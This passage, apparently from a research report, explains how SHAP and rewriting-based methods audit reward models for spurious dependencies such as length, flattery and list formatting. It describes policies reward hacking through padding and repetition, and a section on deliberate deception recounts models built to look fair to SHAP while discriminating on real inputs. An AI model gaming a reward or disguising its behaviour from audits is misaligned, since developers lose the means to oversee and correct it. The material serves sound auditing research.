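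Copies can also change the contributions of other indicators. Suppose a response gains a point only if it is both accurate and long, and both properties are so rare that knowing just one leaves the expected score near zero. Accuracy and length then receive half a point each. If the list contains two copies of length, conditional SHAP assigns 2/3 to accuracy and 1/6 to each copy, so length's total falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Kumar and colleagues derive the general formula and warn that two audits of effectively the same model could produce different results because they used different lists.

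The best remedy is to make the related indicators a single player from the start. In the last example, this restores the half point for length, whereas adding up the separate contributions afterwards would leave length at 1/3. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that, for some very simple functions with one group of correlated features, contributions from groups can represent the function but contributions from single features cannot.

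Hemenway and Wolfe removed one indicator from each pair with a correlation above .90 before their factor analysis, but their random forests used all 61 indicators. The SHAP ranking therefore still contained several composite indicators that shared sentence count as a component.

### The choice of background data

A poor background can make a rare effect look dominant. Take the earlier example of a refusal that lowers the score by 3 points and occurs in 2% of responses. A developer could record refusals as 1 and other responses as 0, or the other way round. The choice is arbitrary, but it changes mean absolute SHAP if the background is a single response with every indicator at zero:

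| Background | Refusals recorded as 1 | Refusals recorded as 0 |
|---|---|---|
| One response with all zeros | 0.06 | 2.94 |
| All responses | 0.12 | 0.12 |

In the top right cell, the background response is a refusal, so the other 98% of responses each receive 3 points for not refusing. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) makes the same objection to all-zero baselines, because zero can have an arbitrary meaning. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) also considers the average prediction more intuitive than the prediction for one chosen input. But Kumar and colleagues note that the average prediction may not match any real case. For example, if half of the responses score 0 and half score 4, the base value is 2, even though no response scores 2.

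SHAP attributions can also mislead when the background is drawn from many prompts. Answers to programming questions may be much longer than answers to questions about dates. A programming answer of ordinary length would then receive a large positive contribution from length, even if every alternative answer to the same prompt were just as long. This contribution does not help predict the effect of reinforcement learning, which compares responses to the same prompt.

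The remedy is to use other responses to the same prompt as the background, which holds the prompt fixed. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest something similar for loan decisions, where the baseline could share the features an applicant cannot change.

Small backgrounds also add an error that doesn't shrink as the developer explains more responses. The sample average of a standardised indicator typically differs from the true average by about 0.1 with 100 background responses and about 0.045 with 500. In a linear model, this error shifts the indicator's contribution by the same amount in every response, so it cancels when the developer subtracts one response's contributions from another's. This is another reason to explain differences within pairs.

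### Effects that cancel or combine

Averaging can hide a strong effect whose direction differs between kinds of prompt. Suppose that a reward model adds 0.3 points per standard deviation of length on requests for advice and subtracts 0.3 on factual questions, and that the two kinds of prompt are equally common. A surrogate whose features don't indicate the kind of prompt will find no effect of length, so every SHAP value for length will be zero, and so will their mean absolute value. Under the assumptions of the earlier length example, with β = 0.1, reinforcement learning would still make advice three standard deviations longer and factual answers three standard deviations shorter.

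Adding an indicator for the kind of prompt reveals only half of length's effect, because the Shapley value splits the joint effect equally between the two features. Each gets a mean absolute SHAP of 0.12. Analysing the two kinds of prompt separately gives length its full value of 0.24 in both. A developer who suspects that an effect depends on the kind of prompt should therefore analyse each kind separately, with its own background data.

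Kumar and colleagues prove more generally that if a score is the product of several independent indicators that each average zero, SHAP divides each score equally among them, whatever their values. Suppose the score is length times flattery, both measured in standard deviations from their averages, and a response has a length of 3 and a flattery of 0.1. Its score is 0.3, so each indicator contributes 0.15. But raising flattery by one standard deviation would add 3 points, while raising length by one would add only 0.1. SHAP interaction values would at least show that the whole score comes from the combination of the two.

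Kumar and colleagues trace this weakness partly to additivity, which they argue has little justification outside additive models. This objection is weaker for reward models because developers work with sums and differences of scores. Additivity keeps the contributions to these sums and differences consistent, but it doesn't make them informative about interactions.

### Contributions and human preferences

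A feature's SHAP value can correctly describe its contribution to a reward model's score but misrepresent how much labellers care about it. Suppose labellers care only about thoroughness, and their log-odds of preferring a response rise by 1 for each standard deviation of thoroughness. The reward model cannot detect thoroughness, so it estimates it from length, which has a 0.8 correlation with thoroughness. Its score is then 0.8 times length, measured in standard deviations.

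For a response one standard deviation longer than average, SHAP gives length a contribution of 0.8. This correctly describes the reward model. But if someone pads a response to make it one standard deviation longer, the model will predict that 69% of labellers prefer the padded version, even though labellers are indifferent between the two.

SHAP doesn't measure this gap between the model and the labellers, which is what the developer hopes to find. The contribution would also be 0.8 if labellers really valued length. Janzing and colleagues state this limit when they confine their causal argument to the algorithm's inputs and output. Verhoeven and colleagues likewise distinguish features that cause a human preference from features that only accompany it.

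Some methods add causal assumptions to the calculation. Kumar and colleagues discuss one such method, asymmetric Shapley values, which Frye and colleagues proposed in 2019. It averages only over orders in which causes join before their effects. In the example with L and D, a developer might assume that adding detail makes a response longer. Detail then joins first and receives 0.8, and length receives the remaining 0.2. If the developer assumed that length came first, length would receive 1 and detail would receive 0.

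*cc-Shapley* (2026) also argues that measures of importance need causal context. Such methods have the advantage of making the assumptions visible, but Kumar and colleagues regard the sensitivity to prior knowledge as a serious limitation. The assumptions in this example also concern how length and detail are related in the responses, and don't explain why a labeller chose one response over another.

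### Contributions and the effect of a change

Even with a single indicator, increasing the indicator can lower the score when its contribution is positive. People often read a positive contribution as a sign that the score would rise. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a score of 2 − (x − 1)², where x is a standardised input. If x is length, a response with x = 1 scores 2. The average score is 0, so length contributes +2, but making the response either longer or shorter would lower its score.

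An attribution of zero can also mislead. In a linear reward model with a length bonus, a response of average length gets an attribution of zero for length, even though each extra word would raise its score.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) generalises these cases. It shows that an input's SHAP contribution for one example may not reveal how the model would respond to a small change in that input. SHAP compares the example with background data that may be far from it. Changing the model's predictions far from the example can therefore give the contribution any value without changing the model's behaviour near the example.

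No rule based on the contributions for that example can therefore reliably beat guessing. If a rule is guaranteed to flag any model with a certain behaviour at least 80% of the time, then in the worst case it will also flag a model without the behaviour at least 80% of the time. The theorem covers any method whose contributions add up to the prediction minus the base value and which treats the parts of an additive model separately. It also requires the model to be flexible enough to represent certain piecewise linear functions, as most neural networks are.

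A worst case might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average performance. In a family of simple curves with random coefficients, the contribution's sign didn't match the direction of the local effect at least a quarter of the time. They then trained neural networks on eight standard datasets and varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP was close to random guessing at predicting whether an increase would raise the output, and at identifying which inputs affected the output most. Methods that use only the model's behaviour near the example could do better on simple tabular data, but every method was close to random guessing on images.

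These results are a strong reason not to infer the effect of an edit from one waterfall plot. They matter less for finding dependencies across a dataset, because the theorem assumes the user sees contributions for only one example. In an additive model, a dependence plot for length shows the whole relation between length and the score, up to a constant, so it reveals a length bonus even though the contribution at average length is zero. Interactions make the plot harder to read, but it still contains much more information than the contribution for one example.

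Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model many times. Querying a surrogate is easy because a developer can change the length indicator and recalculate the prediction, but querying the reward model requires changing the text itself.

### When the deciding indicator gets nothing

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva call an indicator relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of indicators whose values are enough to fix the prediction. They show that an irrelevant indicator can have a non-zero Shapley value while a relevant one has a value of zero.

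A small reward model shows how this happens. A refusal scores 1 whatever its length. A response that doesn't refuse scores 4 if it is short and 0 if it is long. The four combinations are equally common, so the base value is 1.5. Consider a long refusal:

| Known indicators | Expected score |
|---|---|
| none | 1.5 |
| refusal | 1 |
| length | 0.5 |
| refusal and length | 1 |

The refusal lowers the expected score by 0.5 if it is added first and raises it by 0.5 if it is added second, so its SHAP value is zero. Length has a SHAP value of −0.5. Yet the refusal alone fixes the score at 1, so shortening the response would not change the score.

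The follow-up paper *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such misrankings exist for yes-or-no functions with any number of variables. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives examples with continuous inputs and outputs, which are closer to reward models. According to *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), one cause is that the Shapley value counts sets of features that an explanation should exclude.

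How much this matters depends on the purpose. SHAP poorly explains why one refusal scored 1. But length is relevant to a developer who wants to know what the reward model depends on, because it changes the score of other responses by 4 points. Across the four combinations, mean absolute SHAP is 1 for length and 0.5 for refusal, so the analysis would reveal both. The proofs establish that misleading cases exist, but not how common they are among trained reward models.

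The critics have become less hostile to Shapley values. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) argue that the fault lies in how SHAP defines the value of a set of features. They propose a new definition that they say removes the known flaws, and a practical way to estimate the resulting scores. Their experiments are preliminary, and the scores show which features hold a prediction fixed, which is not always what a developer wants to know.

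### Deliberate deception

Model builders can also manipulate interventional SHAP's explanations because it relies on unrealistic combinations of feature values. Kumar and colleagues describe an attack, published in 2020, in which Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated illegally on realistic inputs but behaved differently on the artificial inputs that KernelSHAP creates. The explanations made the models look fair.

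The earlier example with L and D shows why this works. Each real response got the same score from all three models, but the contributions differed because the models scored long responses without detail differently. Someone who wanted to hide a length bonus could choose those scores so that all the credit went to detail.

A developer checking their own reward model is unlikely to face such an attack, but a company that buys a reward model might. A surrogate fitted to scores for real responses offers some protection. Only the surrogate receives the artificial combinations, so the reward model cannot treat them differently. Methods that delete words are more vulnerable because they send fragments of text to the reward model. A model could detect these fragments and score them in a way that hides its usual behaviour.

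### Do explanations help people find faults?

Even a correct attribution is useful only if people interpret it properly. Kumar and colleagues review several studies that suggest they often don't. In 2020, Kaur and colleagues found that many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP's output represented but still used it to judge whether a model was ready for deployment. In 2019, Weerts and colleagues found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether predictions were correct. At a company that Passi and Jackson observed, managers approved of a model because its most important features matched their intuition, and a data scientist explained away the surprising ones as the product of complex mathematics.

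Interpreting SHAP attributions to fit prior expectations is especially risky for reward models. If SHAP ranks response length highly, a developer who expects a length bonus may accept the result too easily, while one who trusts the preference data may explain it as harmless.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) directly tested whether explanations can detect spurious correlations in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained image classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs after planting a false clue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) in one class of images. They counted a model as dependent on the clue if adding it to other images made the model predict that class more than 85% of the time. They then compared explanations of the dependent models with those of normal models.

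The attribution methods could reveal the tag and the stripes if the researchers knew what to look for and supplied images that contained them. They were less effective for the blur. When the images did not contain the clue, none of the methods could conclusively distinguish the faulty models from normal ones. The methods also wrongly indicated that normal models relied on a clue.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to judge whether a dog-breed classifier was fit to use. No type of explanation helped participants detect the problem if they had not been warned about possible false clues. Among those who had been warned, only a method that tests for a named concept helped, and only for visible clues. SmoothGrad, the attribution method in this study, did not help either group.

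None of these attribution methods was SHAP, and all the data were images, so the results don't transfer directly to reward models. Adebayo and colleagues cite work on text by Bastings and colleagues, who found that how well attribution methods worked depended on the task and the false clue. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may detect unknown clues. But its method compares explanations of models with and without the clue, and a developer with only one reward model usually has no clean model to compare it with.

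A list of indicators contains only properties that someone has already decided to measure, such as length or flattery, so using SHAP with one resembles testing for named concepts. This makes SHAP better placed to find a length bonus than a heat map is to reveal an unsuspected hospital tag. SHAP loses this advantage for any property missing from the list.

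## How can a developer test whether a flagged dependency is real and harmful?

A large SHAP contribution justifies examining an indicator, but not yet changing the reward model. Accuracy should have a large contribution. An attribution is not a causal effect, so length may have a large contribution only because longer answers tend to contain more information. A dependency is real if changing the property alone changes the reward model's score, and harmful if the developer does not want that change. Developers can get some evidence with little effort from a list written in advance and from known failures, but the best evidence comes from rewriting responses and scoring them again.

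### Deciding in advance what should count

Before looking at any SHAP values, the developer should record which indicators ought to affect the score, and in which direction. Otherwise, the developer can easily justify almost any ranking afterwards.

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes target features, the values that developers intend to teach, from spoiler features, the properties that a reward model picks up by accident. The paper applies this distinction to HH-RLHF, a dataset meant to make models helpful and harmless. GPT-4 Turbo labelled every conversation on 19 features. Helpfulness and harmlessness were the targets, and the other 17, including eloquence and positive sentiment, were spoilers.

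The researchers then fitted a regression to the reward model's scores:

score = constant for the prompt + sum over features of β × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0) + error

The feature's imprint, β, estimates how many points the feature adds when the other labels stay the same. Each prompt has its own constant, so the estimate is based on differences between responses to the same prompt.

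Revel and colleagues compared two small reward models from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. Only one had HH-RLHF in its training data.

| Feature | Type | Imprint without HH-RLHF | Imprint with HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | target | −0.85 | 2.09 |
| Eloquence | spoiler | 1.40 | 0.81 |

The change in harmlessness is what the dataset's makers would have wanted. The imprint of eloquence shrank but did not disappear.

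In a linear surrogate, an imprint of 2.09 would give harmlessness a mean absolute SHAP of 0.67 if 80% of responses were harmless and harmlessness were independent of the other features. Mean absolute SHAP also depends on how common a feature is, so the imprint is easier than mean absolute SHAP to compare with a target set in advance.

An imprint is only an association. The labelling instructions printed in the *SEAL* preprint (2024) do not include length, so if eloquent answers are usually longer, some of the 0.81 imprint for eloquence could be due to length. Revel and colleagues also found that some labels changed when a different language model did the labelling.

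A division into targets and spoilers is too coarse for a developer's own list. Breaching someone's privacy counts as a spoiler in this scheme, yet the paper describes a penalty for it as desirable. A more useful list gives a direction for each indicator and separates the cases where the direction changes. For a general assistant it might begin like this:

| Indicator | Intended effect on the score |
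|---|---|
| Factual error | lower |
| Refusal of a harmful request | higher |
| Refusal of a harmless request | lower |
| Agreement with a false claim by the user | lower |
| Extra length with the same content | none |

Revel and colleagues suggest publishing feature labels with preference datasets, which would give developers testable objectives before they train anything. Their preprint acknowledges that they have no systematic way to decide what counts as a spoiler and that they chose their own set by trial and error and manual review.

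### Comparing known failures with ordinary responses

Some indicators, such as a confident tone, will be hard to classify in advance because they may accompany both good and bad answers. If the developer already has examples of bad responses that scored well, they can check which SHAP contributions are unusually high in those responses.

*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this after reinforcement learning has finished. It reconstructs a reward function from the trained policy's behaviour, then applies a sparse autoencoder, a network that expresses the reward function's internal activity as a combination of a few active features at a time. Each feature's contribution is its activity times a fixed weight, and the contributions add up to approximately the reward. These contributions can be compared in the same way as SHAP values.

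Simply flagging the features with the largest contributions on hacked responses would pick out helpfulness, because helpfulness raises most scores. The index therefore compares each feature with its normal level:

index = (average contribution on hacked responses − average on ordinary responses) / standard deviation on ordinary responses

Beigi and colleagues flag a feature if its average contribution on hacked responses is positive and its index is above 2.0. An invented example shows the effect:

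| Feature | Average on hacked responses | Average on ordinary responses | Standard deviation on ordinary responses | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the question | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Restates the question | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 2.7 |

Answering the question contributes three times as much to the hacked responses' scores, but only restating it is flagged.

The method worked well on the failures it was designed for. For a model with a length bias, it flagged 22 features in four groups: verbose elaboration, repetition, needless caveats and list-like padding. The total contribution of the flagged features distinguished hacked responses from others with a ROC-AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.79 for a simple length rule.

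However, the index can miss a common fault. Suppose a feature adds a fixed bonus whenever it is present. If it occurs in a proportion p of ordinary responses, its index cannot exceed √((1 − p)/p), even if every hacked response has it. A feature found in half of ordinary responses can therefore reach only 1, and one found in more than 20% cannot pass the threshold of 2.0. The size of the bonus doesn't affect the index, because doubling the bonus also doubles the standard deviation. A low index is therefore weak evidence that a widespread habit, such as using bullet points, is harmless.

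Hacked responses have high scores by definition, so anything that raises the score tends to be more common among them. Comparing them with good responses that scored equally well would reduce this problem.

The threshold of 2.0 also needs care because the test used to support it is much easier to pass. Beigi and colleagues use a permutation test, which draws 1,000 random sets of ordinary responses and checks how often their index is as high as the one observed. With 100 hacked examples, the index of a random set typically varies by only about 0.1, so an index of 0.4 would be very unlikely to arise by chance, although it is far below the threshold. The main text selects features by the threshold, but the appendix selects them by the test, which could give a very different list. The threshold is the better guide to how distinctive a feature is, because the test only rules out chance.

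The formula doesn't require a trained policy, so a developer could calculate the index from SHAP contributions before reinforcement learning. The failures could come from an earlier model, or from high-scoring samples that reviewers judged to be poor. Beigi and colleagues say roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples are needed. They did not test using the index before reinforcement learning, and they note that collecting the examples requires some idea of what reward hacking looks like.

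### Changing the property and scoring again

A developer can rewrite a response to change one property and observe how the reward model's score changes, without relying on a surrogate. Lists and comparisons use unaltered responses, in which length, tone and content are mixed together.

*Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) starts with two responses to the same prompt and the reward model's choice between them. For each of 15 attributes, such as harmlessness, clarity and verbosity, GPT-4o finds the relevant words in a response, then rewrites the response around them to make the preferred response worse or the other one better. A rewrite that flips the reward model's choice is called a counterfactual, and one that leaves it unchanged is called a semifactual.

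Three small OpenAssistant reward models were tested on 150 comparisons from each of three datasets. The table shows how often a model's choice could be flipped by changing the preferred response and also by changing the rejected one. The last column shows the results when GPT-4o made random changes instead.

| Dataset | Rewrites guided by attributes | Random rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, harmless part | 69% | 22% |
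| HH-RLHF, helpful part | 80% | 21% |
| HelpSteer2 | 33% | 4% |

Part of the advantage comes from the instructions, which told GPT-4o to make the response better or worse, while the random rewrites had no direction. The figures for HelpSteer2 may be lower because the researchers kept only pairs with a clear winner.

A larger analysis sampled 500 comparisons from each dataset, kept those on which all three models agreed, and measured how often each attribute flipped the choice. On the harmless data, one model was most sensitive to harmlessness, avoiding an answer, private information and neutrality. It was the only one of the three trained on this dataset, which is some evidence that the method detects real differences.

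The average change in score is easier to interpret as a measure of a dependency's size than the flip rate, which also depends on how close the original scores were. A rewrite that lowers the leading response's score by 0.5 points flips all pairs with a lead under 0.5 and no pairs with a larger lead, so the same dependency will look stronger in a dataset of close pairs.

A single surprising rewrite can also suggest a more precise test. In one example, GPT-4o made a refusal less polite by inserting "the hell", and the score rose. Jiang and colleagues then collected 110 pairs that differed in this way. The three small models scored the rude version higher in 75%, 51% and 56% of pairs. Two stronger models with 8 billion parameters did so in 30% and 15%. With 110 pairs, 51% and 56% are consistent with no preference, so those two small models may only have failed to penalise rudeness, while the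 one at 75% seems to have rewarded it.

These rewrites are less suitable for testing length because the instructions define verbosity by both the number of relevant details and whether the response is too long. GPT-4o could make a response more verbose by adding facts or by adding padding, and the developer needs to distinguish the two.

Revel and colleagues ran a simpler rewriting test on a random 1% of HH-RLHF. They had a language model change the style of responses while keeping the meaning, and used only those whose helpfulness and harmlessness labels stayed the same. The reward model ranked 71% of the rewritten pairs correctly, three percentage points fewer than before. Only changes in sentiment clearly predicted the new errors. The odds of an error rose by 13% when the chosen response became less positive and by 12% when the rejected response became more positive. However, rewriting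 can change much more than sentiment.

### Correcting for the side effects of rewriting

A language model asked to shorten an answer may also fix its spelling, flatten its tone or drop an example. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) corrects for these unintended changes by rewriting the response to change the property being tested, rewriting the result to change it back, and comparing the two rewrites with each other.

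Suppose that a reward model gives these scores:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Original long answer | 3.0 |
| Short rewrite | 2.6 |
| Short version rewritten to be long again | 2.9 |

Comparing the original with the short rewrite gives a naive estimate of 0.4 for the effect of length. But the last version, which is also long, scores 0.1 less than the original, so the rewriter must have changed something else, perhaps by removing a friendly opening. Neither rewrite would have that opening, so the difference of 0.3 between them is a better estimate.

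A real analysis averages this difference over many responses, because the side effects in any one of them may not cancel. Reber and colleagues prove that the average is correct under two conditions:

- The side effects must not depend on the direction of the rewrite.
- They must add to the score separately, without changing how much the property itself is worth.

A developer cannot tell from the three scores whether the conditions hold. Suppose instead that the short rewrite changed only the length, and that the rewriter adds stock phrases whenever it lengthens an answer, which lower the score by 0.1 points. The three scores would be the same, but the true effect of length would be 0.4. The simplest way to notice the added phrases is to read a sample of the rewrites.

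Reber and colleagues checked the method by estimating how much starting a film review with a vowel changes a reward model's score. The correct answer should be zero. They added typing errors only to the reviews that started with a vowel, knowing that GPT-4o corrects such errors without being asked. In one case, the original scored −7.6 and both rewrites scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that the opening vowel lowers the score by two points, but comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero. Across the dataset, the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero as the number of errors grew, while the other estimates moved further from zero.

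A second check tested a classifier that judges whether a review is positive. Its judgment should not depend on length, but the reviews were selected so that longer ones were increasingly likely to be positive. A plain comparison of long and short reviews then showed a large effect of length, but the double rewrite did not.

The correction also changed the results for widely used reward models, where plain comparisons gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than the double rewrites did. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the reported length bias in reward models may come from how people measured it. A SHAP analysis of unedited responses has a similar weakness because it adjusts only for the indicators on its list.

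Shortening long answers may have a different effect from lengthening short ones, and Reber and colleagues estimate the two separately. A developer who worries that reinforcement learning will make answers longer should look first at the effect of lengthening. Rewriting text is cheap. Two rewrites of each of 25,000 film reviews cost about $60.

Other work handles the side effects of rewriting differently. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) compares two rewrites of the same response with the same content but different lengths, so any general polish from rewriting should affect both. *BiasReducer* (2026) measures seven attributes inside the reward model and reserves an extra component for changes common to its rewrites, so that these changes do not count towards any of the seven.

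### Asking people about the same pairs

A real effect may be one that people want. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* by showing people pairs of responses made with the double-rewrite method. They studied length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 pairs for each and three human judgements per pair. They compared the majority's choices with those of four reward models and three language models acting as judges.

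A strong preference is not enough to show that a dependency is harmful. The models preferred the version with list formatting 89.5% of the time, a result that would put formatting near the top of a SHAP ranking. Yet the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of these pairs, the lowest rate for any of the five properties, compared with more than half for jargon and vagueness. A developer who corrected the strongest dependency first would have started with a preference that people mostly shared.

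A developer has to compare the reward model's choices with people's choices pair by pair, because both could, in an extreme case, choose the sycophantic version half of the time and never agree. Reward models and people chose it at similar rates but disagreed on a substantial share of the pairs.

The pairs for length are less convincing. In the published example, the short answer says exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long version adds jogging, cycling and a recommended 30 minutes a day, and it uses harder words. Someone might prefer the long version for its extra information or dislike it for its vocabulary, rather than because of its length.

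People may enjoy flattery that a developer has decided not to reward, and in that case the list the developer wrote in advance should take priority over people's choices. A dependency is problematic if the score changes when the property alone changes, the change conflicts with the developer's list or with human judgements that the developer accepts, and the effect is large enough to matter in training. The last condition depends on β, the strength of the KL penalty. Under the best possible policy, a difference of 0.3 points multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response by about 20 if β is 0.1, but by only 1.35 if β is 1.

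### A worked decision on length

Suppose SHAP ranks length highly, and the developer has specified that extra length with the same content should have no effect. The double rewrite gives the average scores from the earlier example, 2.6 for short versions and 2.9 for long ones. This confirms that lengthening an answer raises its score, but the longer versions may contain more information.

The developer therefore asks a language model to expand each short version into two longer versions of equal length. One repeats and rephrases the original content, and the other adds relevant facts. A reviewer checks that the first contains nothing new and that the facts added to the second are correct. The reward model scores every version, and people compare each longer version with the short one.

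Under the Bradley-Terry model, a lead of 0.3 predicts that 57% of people will prefer the higher-scoring response. Four possible results lead to different decisions:

| Gain from padding | Gain from added facts | People who prefer the padded version to the short one | People who prefer the informative version to the short one | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 40% | 57% | Correct the length bonus |
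| 0 | 0.3 | 40% | 57% | Don't correct for length |
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 40% | 57% | Correct only the bonus for padding |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 57% | 57% | Follow the list written in advance |

In the first row, the reward model rewards padding as much as information. It predicts that most people will prefer the padded version, but most prefer the short one. A model trained on this reward with reinforcement learning could raise its score by repeating itself, which justifies a correction.

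In the second row, longer answers score higher because they contain more information. SHAP flagged length because the two occurred together in the data. Penalizing length would lower the scores of informative answers that people prefer. The reward model has no length bonus to remove, but it is still imperfect because padding doesn't change the score, even though people dislike it. Before accepting this result, the developer should check different kinds of prompt separately, in case opposite effects have cancelled out.

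In the third row, padding alone adds 0.15 points, so a correction should remove that amount and keep the extra points for useful facts. In the last row, people like the padding, and the reward model has learned their preference accurately. Whether to correct it depends on the system's purpose, which is why the developer needed to write the list first.

Testing human preference takes more pairs than testing the reward model's scores. If the effect of padding varies between responses with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, 100 responses are enough to tell an average gain of 0.3 points from zero. About 350 independent human judgements give an 80% chance of distinguishing a 57% preference from an even split.

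## How can dependencies be found that no indicator measures?

SHAP divides a score only among the indicators on the developer's list. If a reward model rewards a property that isn't on the list, a surrogate attributes part of the effect to listed indicators that tend to occur with that property. The rest of the effect becomes part of the surrogate's error. Developers can use a program to propose such properties from the responses, the scores or the reward model's internal state.

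Suppose that a reward model follows this rule:

score = quality + 0.3 × flattery

The developer's list contains quality and the number of exclamation marks, but not flattery. All three are standardised and normally distributed, and quality is independent of the other two. More flattering responses tend to use more exclamation marks (correlation 0.6). A linear surrogate gives exclamation marks a weight of 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, although the reward model ignores them. The surrogate's R² is 0.95, so the list seems to include everything important.

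The developer might respond by subtracting 0.18 × exclamation marks from the score. With β = 0.1, the best policy would then use exactly as many exclamation marks as the starting policy. Flattery would still rise by 1.9 standard deviations, compared with 3 without the correction. A developer who counted exclamation marks after training would think the correction had worked.

If flattery and exclamation marks were uncorrelated, the whole effect of flattery would go into the error, as the effect of the missing length indicator did in the earlier example.

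Something similar happens with real preference data. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) estimated which features of a response predict human choices, normally controlling for the difference in word count. Without that control, features that resemble length appeared among the preferences.

### Asking a language model for concepts

A language model can read pairs of responses and suggest why one of them won. Calderon, Ein-Dor and Reichart (2025), in *Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences*, built a four-step method on this idea:

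1. Gemini 1.5 Pro reads batches of preference pairs from similar tasks and proposes concepts that might explain the choices, such as clarity. The program then merges duplicates and has the language model define each concept.
2. For each pair, the language model records which response fits each concept better (1 for the first, −1 for the second and 0 for a tie).
3. A logistic regression predicts the choices from these numbers. A concept's weight in a domain such as food or law is a weight shared by all domains plus an adjustment for that domain.
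4. The researchers read the weights as the explanation.

Calderon and colleagues explained 12 sources of preference: human choices, nine set-ups in which a language model acts as the judge, and two reward models. Clarity, authority and confidence had large weights for people. Accuracy and factuality were among the top concepts for GPT-4o but had no weight for people. Calderon and colleagues suggest that non-experts favour answers that sound expert because they can't easily check the content. Most of the human data came from votes on Reddit, so the results for people may not hold for paid labellers.

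The regression predicted the two reward models' choices with about 70% accuracy, compared with 78% to 85% for the judges. Much of what influenced the reward models' choices was therefore missing from the concepts or didn't fit a weighted sum of them.

A second test gave similar results. The researchers told two language models to write responses that emphasised the four concepts with the largest weights for QRM, one of the reward models. They then had QRM compare these responses with ordinary ones.

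| Writer | Win rate with the top four concepts | Win rate with four random concepts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 55% | 44% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 50% | 36% |

The top concepts clearly worked better than random ones, so the weights contain information about QRM. But following the top concepts gave little or no advantage over an ordinary response. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge and GPT-4o-mini as the writer, the same procedure won 86% of comparisons.

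The concepts are also abstract and mostly positive, such as helpfulness, expertise and professionalism. A language model asked to explain why a response won tends to give reasons that sound good, so a large weight on "professionalism" might come from bullet points. In six of the eight domains, the researchers had also selected pairs of similar length, so the method had little chance of finding a length bonus there. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not causal and needs many calls to a language model. They suggest reusing one list of concepts to explain many sources of preference, which saves money but could miss a property that only the reward model rewards.

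### Searching for biases directly

*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) describes a program that searches for attributes that a reward model scores highly but a good judge would mark down. The program samples responses to prompts on one topic, scores them, and has a language model list the attributes that are more common in the high-scoring ones. Other language models then rewrite responses with and without each attribute. The program keeps an attribute if adding it raises the reward and makes a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, less likely to choose the response. A language model then proposes variations on the best attributes, and the program repeats the process.

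The tested reward model, Skywork-V2-8B, was then at the top of RewardBench 2, a newer version of RewardBench. The search found that, on prompts about politics, the model often preferred responses with three spaces between words. The table shows the steps that led to this finding.

| Round | Attribute | Average change in reward | Judge's win rate for the attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
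| 1 | Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The starting point was one sampled response that happened to contain a typing error, triple spacing. Hardly any developers would have listed this as an indicator, but a rule could measure it exactly once it was listed.

The search also found a preference for unsupported quotations in answers about invented events. Wang and colleagues then tested specific false details about such events. These details raised the reward by 2.5 points on average, but the judge preferred them only 16% of the time.

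Some preferences appeared only on certain prompts. List formatting added 2.3 points on requests for how-to guides but had almost no average effect on a broad mixture of prompts (+0.02), so a search over the broad mixture alone would have missed this preference.

Of the 17 candidates that reached the final test, ten passed for both the reward model and the judge. Not all ten are obviously faults. One was the suggestion that a distressed user who believed in a conspiracy theory should see a mental health professional. A developer would still have to decide whether to trust the judge on such cases. The method will also miss any bad preference that the judge shares. It is poorly suited to finding a dependence on length, because its instructions discourage rewrites that substantially change a response's length or content.

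The search has to generate and test new rewrites for each topic. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a language model to propose explanations directly. The model reads a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring response to the same prompt and names specific behaviours that might explain the difference in reward. To produce training data, the program adds each proposed behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The proposal becomes a positive example if adding the behaviour raises the reward and removing it lowers the reward. Otherwise, it becomes a negative example.

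After training, 38% to 48% of the proposals passed both tests, depending on the reward model and the language model used as the explainer. The figure was 35% to 38% for GPT-4o and 19% to 23% for the earlier method of Jiang and colleagues, which uses a fixed list of attributes. Open-ended proposals therefore did better than a fixed list here. But most still failed at least one test, even when the explainer had been trained on the reward model's responses to edits, so developers should treat them as candidates for testing.

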